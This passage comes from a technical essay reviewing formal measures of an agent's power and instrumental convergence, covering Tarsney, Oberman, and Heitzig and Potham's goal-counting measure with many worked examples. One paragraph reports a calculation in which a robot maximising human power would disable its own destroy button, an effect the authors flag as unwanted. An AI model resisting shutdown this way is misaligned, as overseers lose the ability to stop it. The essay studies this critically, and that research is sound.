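
The permuted relations can rank situations that offer different outcomes. For example, permuted inclusion ranks a choice between A and B as giving more power than a guarantee of C. But the extra options may help only agents that would have chosen the larger set anyway.

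In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into one of the two available from going down, so going down gives more power. But an agent goes down only if it prefers the second outcome to the first, as half of all random agents do. The additional lottery helps only those agents, so convergence is not strict.

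Even the claim of weak convergence needs a correction. Consider these three lotteries, each of which is a permutation of the others.

| Lottery | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| M | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| N | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

By permuted inclusion, L and M give equal power, so a random agent should be equally likely to choose either. But L gives the first outcome 1/3 more probability than M does, and gives each of the other two 1/6 less, so an agent prefers L exactly when the first outcome is better than a 50/50 chance of either of the other two. If nearly all agents value one outcome at about 1 and the others at about 0, about two thirds of them choose M. If nearly all instead value one outcome at about 0 and the others at about 1, about two thirds choose L. Both distributions can meet Tarsney's three conditions.

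Tarsney's proof assumes that a random agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its permuted copy as the reverse. This is true if the permutation swaps outcomes in pairs, because swapping the agent's utilities in the same pairs reverses its preference. It can fail if the permutation cycles three outcomes, as it does here. Turner and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem by allowing only pairwise swaps, and Tarsney's proof works with the same restriction.

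Permuted interiority also needs the restriction, and with it is strictly convergent. Call the smaller set J and its permuted copy K. The larger set contains K and everything close to it. A random agent is as likely to prefer J to K as K to J. Agents that prefer K to J also prefer the larger set to J. Some agents that prefer J to K do so by such a small margin that the lotteries around K make them prefer the larger set to J. A random agent is therefore more likely to choose the larger set, but not certain to, because J might be a lottery that strongly favours one outcome, and some agents will care about little else.

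### Why no ranking can be complete

All four relations leave many pairs of trees unranked. Tarsney considers giving each tree a numerical score, which would rank every pair. The score is the highest probability with which the agent can bring about something in a given set of outcomes, averaged over every such set. But he proves that no complete ranking can be even weakly convergent under his conditions.

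His proof compares two trees, shown here with three outcomes for simplicity. In the first, the agent removes one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In the second, it raises one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each. The two agents below rank the outcomes in the same order.

| Utilities, worst to best | Remove an outcome | Boost an outcome |
|---|---|---|
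| 0, 0.99, 1 | 0.995 | 0.798 |
| 0, 0.01, 1 | 0.505 | 0.602 |

The first agent mainly wants to avoid its worst outcome, while the second mainly wants to get its best one. If nearly all random agents resemble the first, nearly all will choose to remove an outcome. If they resemble the second, nearly all will choose to boost one. A complete ranking has to put one tree at least as high as the other, so it will be wrong about one of these populations. With n outcomes, the same proof works if the first tree gives each remaining outcome probability 1/(n − 1), and the second gives the chosen outcome 3/(n + 2) and each of the others 1/(n + 2).

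The spacing of the utilities causes the failure. If the worst outcome is worth 0, the middle one m and the best one 1, removing is worth (1 + m)/2 and boosting is worth (3 + m)/5. Removing is therefore better exactly when m is greater than 1/3. Which outcome is best doesn't matter, because the agent can remove or boost any of them. Even if we knew an agent's complete ordering of the outcomes, we could not predict which tree it would choose.

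If utilities are independent and uniform, m exceeds 1/3 in two thirds of cases, so most agents choose to remove an outcome. Cubing all the utilities lowers that share to about 43% without changing any agent's ordering. Tarsney's average over sets of outcomes is 0.69 for removing and 0.65 for boosting, so removing ranks higher in both cases.

Assuming a particular spacing between utilities determines which of two trees a random agent is more likely to choose, but these pairwise comparisons can form a cycle instead of a ranking. Suppose that every agent values one of three outcomes at 1 and the other two at 0, and is equally likely to favour any of the three. Two thirds of agents then prefer tree M to tree L, two thirds prefer N to M, and two thirds prefer L to N. Measures such as POWER avoid this cycle by averaging the agents' utilities instead of counting their choices, but this requires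 a common utility scale.

### Nearly absolute power

The gaps in the ranking hardly matter for some very favourable situations, such as absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can produce every possible lottery, so its situation ranks above all others by inclusion. No agent can do better, whatever order it ranks outcomes in and however far apart their utilities are.

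Absolute power is probably unattainable, but expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change. Suppose an agent can bring about any outcome it likes with 99% probability. If its worst outcome has utility 0 and its best has utility 1, this power is worth at least 0.99 to it, whatever its goals are. Few alternatives will be worth more, although the easy-to-please agent might still prefer to remove its worst outcome, because doing so is worth 0.995 to it.

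How much an agent would risk for such power depends on how its utilities are spaced. Suppose an agent can either take its middle outcome for certain or gamble on absolute power, getting its worst outcome if it fails. If its worst, middle and best outcomes have utilities of 0, 0.01 and 1, it gambles when the chance of failure is below 99%. If the middle utility is 0.99 instead, it gambles only when that chance is below 1%. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less informative about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking more of it is risky.

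Gallow points out that a more likely choice may still be unlikely. Tarsney replies that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be alarming. He also notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power as such, in which case no relation would be absolutely convergent. He expects the weaker forms of convergence to still hold if such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power.

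Power in his sense can be gained without anyone else losing it. If friends are ordering pizza and each would go along with whatever toppings another suggests, they all have absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't give way.

### Comparing possible futures

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) applies inclusion to agents that act over time. Each policy in an MDP determines what share of its discounted time the agent can expect to spend in each state, taking each action. Oberman treats this pattern as a possible future. One state is at least as powerful as another if its set of possible futures includes the other's. This is a partial order, so some states cannot be ranked against each other. In his example, neither a wealthy person who cannot leave the house nor a poor person who can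 travel ranks above the other, because each can do things that the other cannot.

One state's futures include another's exactly when the first state is at least as good as the second under every utility function. If the first state's futures include the second's, the agent can do at least as well from the first state as from the second. If they leave out one of the second state's futures, that future is better than all of the first state's under some utility function. As in Tarsney's proof, a flat boundary between that future and the first state's set of futures gives this utility function, because the expected value of a future is a weighted sum of utilities.

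Taken literally, Oberman's definition never ranks one state of an MDP above another, because every state is better than all the others under at least one utility function. For a state y, one such function gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step it spends in y and subtracts γ times the probability that it will be in y on the next step. After discounting, the expected reward for each later visit to y cancels the amount subtracted one step earlier, so the agent's expected total is 1 if it starts in y and 0 if it starts anywhere else, whatever it does.

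We can repair the definition by leaving out the starting step, as POWER does. Then the futures from a junction with doors to rooms A, B and C include all the futures from a junction with doors to only A and B. The original definition also works if we compare different abilities from the same starting state, such as before and after the agent gets a key.

A measure of power is monotone if it never falls when the set of possible futures grows. A monotone measure therefore never reverses the inclusion order, though it may rank two situations equally where that order ranks one higher. POWER is monotone because adding futures cannot lower the best attainable value under any reward function, and so cannot lower the average over any distribution of reward functions. In the junction example, the third door raises empowerment, and it also raises POWER if the rewards are independent and uniform, but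 it does not change the best attainable value for a robot that likes room C least.

Monotone measures can rank two trees differently when neither includes the other, as with the trees in Tarsney's proof. Empowerment is higher for removing an outcome (0.58 bits) than for boosting one (0.21 bits). The average attainable utility is also higher for removing if utilities are uniform (0.625 versus 0.6). But if we raise all the utilities to the fourth power, the average is higher for boosting (0.291 versus 0.286).

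The inclusion order passes the ordinal test because we can check it using only the available probabilities. The condition about utility functions doesn't change this because it covers all of them, including any produced by relabelling. Foster's ranking of menus also reduces to inclusion when every ordering is possible.

Ignoring the agent's goals also has drawbacks. Like a count of options, the order does not rank walking home above hopping, and it counts a duplicate train as extra power if the two journeys are different outcomes. It cannot compare the hall in the first section's example with room C, even if we know that C is the robot's favourite room.

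## Counting attainable goals and building on an ordering, 2025–2026

The inclusion order requires no assumptions about goals, but it leaves many situations unranked. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham wanted a number for every situation because they were designing a robot that would protect people's power without guessing what those people want. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they proposed counting the goals a person could attain, with less weight for goals the person might fail to attain. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derived most of the formula from axioms.

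In their theory, a goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is at home. The person's capability for a goal is 1 once they have attained it. Before that, it is

capability now = γ · (average capability at the next step),

where γ is a discount factor below 1. Capability is 0 if everything ends without success. It therefore equals the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps to the goal and failures count as 0. This is close to Krakovna and colleagues' reachability, but it uses the person's expected behaviour instead of the best possible policy. If someone doesn't know which button does what, their capability is lower.

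A person's power is then

power = log₂ Σ (capability)^ζ, summed over all possible goals.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so goals that a person can't reliably attain count for less. With ζ = 2, a goal that the person would attain half the time counts as a quarter of a goal. Someone who can choose freely among k goals, with no delay, has a power of log₂ k bits.

We can apply this to the robot in the first section's example. Each of the five rooms is a goal, there is no discounting, and the robot takes the best route to each room. From the hall, its capabilities for rooms A, B, D and E are 0.4, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. With ζ = 2, their squares add up to 1.10, so its power is 0.14 bits. From the entrance, the robot can also reach room C, so the sum rises to 2.10 and power to 1.07 bits. In room C, the sum is 1 and power is 0.

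### What the axioms contribute

Six axioms concern the capability for a single goal:

- Capability depends only on how likely each course of events is.
- It is 0 exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal.
- It is 1 when they have attained the goal and less than 1 before that, because a goal can lose its relevance while they wait.
- Before they attain it, capability depends only on the probabilities of different capabilities at the next step.
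- Improving those prospects always raises capability, and small changes never make it jump.
- If two states have the same chance of leading to some third state, what happens in that third state does not affect which of the two gives more capability.

The last of these is von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, applied to capabilities instead of outcomes. Their theorem then implies that we must calculate capability by applying some increasing function to each possible capability at the next step, averaging the results, and applying another increasing function to the average. The axioms don't require either function to be simple. For example, we could average the squares of the next capabilities, take the square root and multiply by γ. An even chance of success at the next step would then give a capability of 0.71γ instead of 0.5γ. Heitzig and Potham call the plain average a pragmatic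 choice.

Seven more axioms govern the step from capabilities to power.

| Axiom | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Only the list of capabilities matters, not which goal has which | every goal gets the same treatment |
| Power rises continuously with each capability | no capability is ignored |
| A goal with equal capability in two states does not affect which state gives more power | with the first two, power depends on a sum of one term per goal |
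| Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing | the term for a capability of 0 is 0 |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | the terms grow faster than capability does |
| Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor does not change comparisons | each term is a power of capability, with an exponent above 1 |
| The power from two independent situations adds up | power is the logarithm of the sum |

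The fifth axiom is the most debatable. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of attaining one goal and a 10% chance of attaining another. If the first becomes certain and the second impossible, the sum of squares rises from 0.82 to 1. Someone who values having a chance at many things could reasonably call this a loss.

The seventh axiom does not quite fit the rest of the theory. Its proof assumes that the capability for attaining two independent goals together is the product of the separate capabilities. But if the person is sure to attain each goal in one step and γ is 0.9, each capability is 0.9 and the capability for attaining both is also 0.9, while the product is 0.81. The mismatch matters little for comparing states, because taking a logarithm does not change which of two sums is larger.

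The axioms do not fix the value of ζ, and changing it can reverse a comparison. The hall gives the robot slightly more power than room C when ζ = 2, but when ζ = 2.5 the hall's sum is only 0.84, so room C ranks higher even though the robot can never leave it.

Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2 because it makes the power values for complete control and no control equally far from zero. If a person can choose freely among k outcomes, each a separate goal, power is log₂ k. If chance picks the outcome and each is equally likely, power is (1 − ζ)·log₂ k, which is −log₂ k when ζ is 2. But this argument ignores goals the person has already attained. Elsewhere the theory requires every state, including the present one, to belong to some goal, and power can then never be negative.

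### Goals compared with information

Empowerment measures information and does not refer to goals, but it is closely related to this measure of power. Heitzig and Potham prove that power is at least as high as empowerment when the agent makes a single choice, each outcome is a separate goal, ζ is 1, and the agent always picks the best action for its goal.

To see why, let M be the highest probability that any action gives a particular outcome, and let Z be the sum of M over all outcomes. Power is then log₂ Z. Dividing each M by Z gives a reference distribution. Whatever the agent does, no outcome is more than Z times as likely as it is under the reference distribution, so the average log₂ of the ratio between the two probabilities is at most log₂ Z. The information in the agent's actions is the same average, but with the overall distribution of outcomes as the reference. That choice of reference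 makes the average as small as possible, so the information cannot exceed log₂ Z.

In the hall, Z is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2, so power is 1 bit, the same as empowerment. With the sticking door, the robot can keep the door closed for certain or open it half the time, so Z is 1.5 and power is 0.58 bits, while empowerment is 0.32 bits.

When ζ is greater than 1, power can be lower than empowerment, as it is in the hall with ζ = 2. But power is still at least as high as a version of empowerment that subtracts (ζ − 1) times the uncertainty about the outcome once we know the action.

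None of this holds for people who make mistakes. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, where the buttons are secretly swapped, empowerment stays at 0.9 bits, but the person's capability for both goals is 0.

The list of goals determines whether the new measure ignores useless abilities. In the same researchers' seven-switch example, the switches add no power if only the person's four possible goals count. But if every final state counts as a goal, the switches give more power than access to those four goals does, as with empowerment.

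Heitzig and Potham warn that a list of goals can distort the results if it includes more variations of some goals than of others. They suggest making every possible state a goal, which avoids the need for a separate list. In the 2025 paper, however, they had objected that single-state goals would behave badly when someone describes the world in more detail, the same problem that affected counts of options and states.

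### A robot that increases people's power

The measure contains no utilities, so it passes the ordinal test trivially. It also avoids the lack of a common scale for different people's utilities, because capabilities are probabilities and run from 0 to 1 for everyone. Heitzig and Potham use this to combine the power of several people:

total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·power of each person),

where ξ (xi) sets the aversion to inequality. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person's term alone is 1, so the total falls however much power the other gains. The robot will therefore never take away one person's last choice between two goals to benefit one other person who already has such a choice. But the comparison between people still depends on the lists of goals. If we describe one person's goals in more detail, they appear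 more powerful, and the robot gives more weight to the other.

A robot that maximised this total would limit the number of options it offers, whereas one that maximised empowerment would keep adding them. Suppose a person faces k options, each leading to a different goal, and chooses the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With ζ = 2, Heitzig and Potham find that the best number of options is about e^β − 1. If β is 2, this is about six options, with which the person attains their goal 60% of the time and the sum of squares is 2.13. With 20 options, they would succeed only 28% of the time, and the sum would fall to 1.57.

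In the 2025 paper, the researchers also trained a robot in a small grid world. A locked door that only the robot could open kept a simulated human out of part of the grid. Every open cell was a possible goal, and the robot had no information about which one the human wanted. The program learned how the human would try to reach each cell, then rewarded the robot based on the human's power. Both discount factors were 0.99 and ζ was 2. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the human's way.

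The robot learned this sequence without a reward for any single step, which shows that a robot can be trained on the measure in a small world. But the researchers report no comparison with robots trained on other measures. A count of the cells the human can reach would also reward opening the door, so the experiment does not test the more distinctive axioms.

They also calculated what the robot would do about a button that pauses it and another that destroys it. Suppose its help raises the human's effective number of goals to 100, and it expects the human to press each available button with 1% probability at each step. It would leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button for almost any number of goals the human could attain alone. If it expected the human to press the destroy button with only 0.1% probability at each step, it would leave both working, provided the human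 could attain at least about 92 goals without it. Heitzig and Potham list the robot's resistance to being destroyed among the effects people might not want.

### An ordering as a chain of goals

Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as a set of states. They do not rank goals, but this definition offers a way to use an ordering. The following construction is not in their papers.

Each outcome x defines the goal of getting something at least as good as x. If the robot ranks the rooms from A (worst) to E (best), it has five such goals: {A, B, C, D, E}, {B, C, D, E}, {C, D, E}, {D, E} and {E}. Each goal contains the next, so they form a chain. The chain contains the same information as the ordering, because a room's rank is the number of goals that contain it.

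An agent with a single goal maximises its probability of success, as with Weng's two ranks. For a longer chain of goals, the first section's formula for expected utility multiplies the probability of attaining each goal by a step in utility. The ordering determines which goals are in the chain, and the sizes of the steps determine how much each one matters.

This suggests leaving out the steps and comparing states by the threshold probabilities that Gilbert, Weng and Xu used to find quantiles. For each x, the threshold probability is the highest probability with which the agent can get something at least as good as x.

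| Robot's position | At least A | At least B | At least C | At least D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 60% |
| Hall | 100% | 100% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Room C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The entrance ranks at least as high as the other two at every threshold. The hall and room C remain unranked relative to each other, because the hall offers a chance of D or E while room C guarantees C. If C were the robot's favourite room, it would have a threshold probability of 100% at every threshold and would rank above the hall, a ranking that the inclusion order cannot provide.

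Threshold probabilities are ordinal because relabelling the utilities changes neither the goals nor the robot's chances of attaining them. They also avoid some objections to counting options. Walking home ranks above hopping if the person prefers to walk, and a second, identical train adds nothing to the measure.

Threshold probabilities measure how well an agent can do rather than how much control it has. A robot on a conveyor belt to its favourite room has a threshold probability of 100% for every room, even though it can't choose where it goes. When outcomes don't depend on chance, only the best reachable outcome affects the measure, as with indirect utility. To measure the value of keeping options open, we have to consider several possible orderings.

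If we apply Heitzig and Potham's sum to the chain, the ranking of the hall and room C can reverse even though the robot's options stay the same. With ζ = 2, the hall's squared threshold probabilities add up to 3.34 and room C's to 3, so the hall ranks higher. Suppose we add a room that ranks between B and C and that the robot cannot reach from either position. The chain gains the goal of doing at least as well as the new room, for which the threshold probability is 70% from the hall and 100% from room C. The sums become 3.83 and 4, so room C now ranks higher.

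The axiom about unattainable goals doesn't prevent this, because the new goal is attainable even though the new room is not. A sum over the chain weights every step in the ordering equally, so it has the same problem as evenly spaced utilities.

### When the best chances don't combine

Threshold probabilities can also mislead when one state is at least as good as another at every threshold. Suppose there are three outcomes. State S offers a choice between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst. State T gives a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of the middle one.

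| | At least the middle outcome | The best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| S | 100% | 60% |
| T | 100% | 50% |

If the utilities are 0, 0.8 and 1, T is worth more than S, even though S seems better. The gamble in S is worth 0.6 and the certain outcome 0.8, so S is worth 0.8, while T is worth (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9.

The agent in S can be certain of at least the middle outcome or have a 60% chance of the best, but no single plan gives both. The agent in T has a 50% chance of the best outcome without risking the worst. If the middle outcome has utility m, S is worth the larger of 0.6 and m, and T is worth (1 + m)/2. T is therefore better whenever m is between 0.2 and 1. If m is 0.1, S is better, because it is worth 0.6 and T is worth 0.55.

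The underlying problem is well known in research on checking the reliability of computer systems. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with two goals and three actions. One action attains the first goal with probability 0.6 and never the second, and another attains the second with probability 0.8 and never the first. The third attains each goal with probability 0.5. The agent's best chance is 0.6 for the first goal and 0.8 for the second, but it cannot have both of these chances at once. The useful information is the whole set of pairs of probabilities it can achieve, including those it gets by randomising between actions.

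The comparison at each threshold is still reliable for an agent that only wants the best chance of passing one threshold, or the best quantile. For agents that maximise expected utility, we need a stricter rule: S ranks at least as high as T only if, for every lottery available in T, some lottery in S stochastically dominates it. This rule leaves S and T unranked in the example. T's lottery guarantees at least the middle outcome, and an agent in S can match that guarantee only by taking the middle outcome and giving up any chance of the best.

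The stricter rule is also ordinal, and it holds exactly when S is at least as good as T under every utility function that fits the ordering. If S has a dominating lottery for every lottery in T, an agent can do at least as well in S whatever the sizes of the steps in utility. If one of T's lotteries has no dominating lottery in S, Tarsney's argument about flat boundaries, applied to the probabilities of passing each threshold, gives steps under which T is better. None of these steps is negative, because an agent in S can match any probabilities lower than those it can achieve.

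Because this rule uses the ordering, it ranks more pairs than inclusion does, but it ranks fewer than a comparison of threshold probabilities. The method of Etessami and colleagues can check whether a single strategy meets a list of probability targets in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. Comparing two states completely may take much longer, because Etessami and colleagues prove that even with two goals, the number of corners on the curve of best trade-offs can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states.

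### One case, many measures

Averaging over orderings does not remove the need for weights, even when a single plan is best at every threshold. Consider two situations with seven different outcomes between them:

- In X, the agent chooses between two outcomes.
- In Y, a fair coin toss decides whether the agent chooses among four other outcomes or gets a fixed fifth one.

Suppose we know nothing about how the agent ranks the outcomes. We give each outcome a position in the ordering, drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A position of 0.9 means the outcome is better than 90% of some large pool of possible outcomes. The agent always takes the highest-ranked outcome it is offered, so we have not needed utilities so far.

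| Measure | X | Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit | tie |
| Average position | 0.667 | 0.650 | X |
| Average of the position cubed | 0.400 | 0.411 | Y |
| Average optimisation power | 2.16 bits | 2.22 bits | Y |
| Median position | 0.707 | 0.725 | Y |
| Chance of the better result, head to head | 50% | 50% | tie |
| Share of orderings in which it dominates | 2/7 | 2/7 | tie |
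| Sum of squared capabilities over all sets of outcomes | 96 | 76 | X |

Empowerment in X is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In Y, the agent's choice carries 2 bits if the agent can choose among four outcomes and 0 bits otherwise, for an average of 1 bit.

If we ignore timing, POWER would also give the average position for uniform rewards. The best of k outcomes has an average position of k/(k + 1), which is 2/3 in X. In Y, the average is half of 4/5 plus half of 1/2, or 0.65. If we cube the positions before averaging, the best of k outcomes averages k/(k + 3), and Y scores higher than X.

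For optimisation power, an outcome at position u scores −log₂(1 − u) bits. With natural logarithms, the scores of random outcomes are distributed like the lifetimes of light bulbs that fail at random with an average life of 1. The best of k outcomes corresponds to the last of k bulbs to fail. The first failure takes 1/k on average, the next takes another 1/(k − 1), and so on, so the last bulb fails after an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. This is 1.5 for X, and for Y it is 2.08 or 1, with an average of 1.54. Dividing by ln 2 converts these averages to bits, giving 2.16 for X and 2.22 for Y.

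In a head-to-head comparison, the agent in Y gets the better result 4/6 of the time when it can choose among four outcomes, because each of the six outcomes is equally likely to be the best. When it receives the fixed outcome, it does so 1/3 of the time. The average is 1/2.

We can also count orderings, as the power-seeking theorems do, to find how often one situation is better whatever the utilities are. X dominates when one of its two outcomes is the best of all seven, which happens in 2/7 of orderings. Y dominates when both its fixed outcome and the best of its other four beat everything in X. The fixed outcome beats both of X's outcomes in 1/3 of orderings, but in 1/21 of all orderings it does so while the best of the four does not. Y therefore dominates in 1/3 − 1/21 = 2/7 of orderings. In the remaining 3/7, X's best outcome ranks between Y's two possible results, and which situation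 is better depends on the utilities.

In the last row, every set of outcomes is a possible goal, which makes 128 goals, with ζ = 2 and no discounting. In X, the agent is certain to attain the 96 goals that contain at least one of X's two outcomes. In Y, it is certain to attain 60 goals and has a 50% chance of attaining 64 others, which count for a quarter each, so Y's total is 60 + 16 = 76.

X's lead in this row comes partly from the choice of goals and partly from ζ. If only single outcomes count as goals, X still scores higher with ζ = 2, by 2 to 1.25. Under the same goals with ζ = 1, Y scores higher, by 2.5 to 2, because each of its five uncertain outcomes counts as half a goal. Tarsney's relations do not rank X and Y.

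### Where the measures put their weight

As in the calculation of POWER, the best of k outcomes falls below position u with probability uᵏ. The probability of reaching at least position u is therefore 1 − u² in X and 1 − (u⁴ + u)/2 in Y. X's lead is the difference between them:

(u⁴ + u)/2 − u² = u·(1 − u)·(1 − u − u²)/2.

The sign depends only on the last bracket, which is positive when u + u² is less than 1. X is therefore more likely than Y to reach any position up to about 0.618, and less likely to reach any position above that. For example, the chance of reaching at least 0.3 is 91% in X and 85% in Y, but the chance of reaching at least 0.9 is 19% in X and 22% in Y.

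The average position weights every threshold between 0 and 1 equally. X's leads at thresholds below 0.618 add up to 0.026, and Y's leads above it add up to 0.009, so X scores higher by 0.017. Cubing the positions gives the threshold at u a weight of 3u², which is 0.75 at 0.5 and 2.43 at 0.9. Optimisation power gives it a weight proportional to 1/(1 − u), which is five times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5. Both put enough weight on the high thresholds for Y to score higher.

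The median is the position at which the probability of doing at least that well falls to 50%. It is above 0.618 in both situations, so Y ranks higher. If we required a probability of 80% instead, X would rank higher, at 0.447 against 0.379 for Y.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi's *Expected Utility without Utility* (1995) showed that we can read any such weights as the probabilities of an independent random benchmark, like Weng's reference point for ranked rewards. If we scale utility from 0 to 1, a lottery's expected utility is the probability that its outcome is at least as good as the benchmark.

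On this reading, the average position in our example is the probability of doing at least as well as one random outcome from the pool, which is 66.7% in X and 65.0% in Y. The average of the position cubed is the probability of doing at least as well as the best of three random outcomes, which is 40.0% in X and 41.1% in Y. X and Y tie at 50% for the best of two random outcomes. This is the same as the head-to-head comparison, because X provides the best of two random outcomes.

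Castagnoli and Li Calzi call this "a cardinal measure of an ordinal assessment". Whether a result matches the benchmark depends only on the ordering, but how often it does depends on how likely each benchmark is. They suggest the benchmark could represent what the agent would get by staying out of the decision, a minimum it needs but does not know exactly, or what it considers a fair result. They find none of these interpretations completely convincing. An agent's ordering of outcomes doesn't determine whether to compare its result with one random outcome or with the best of three.
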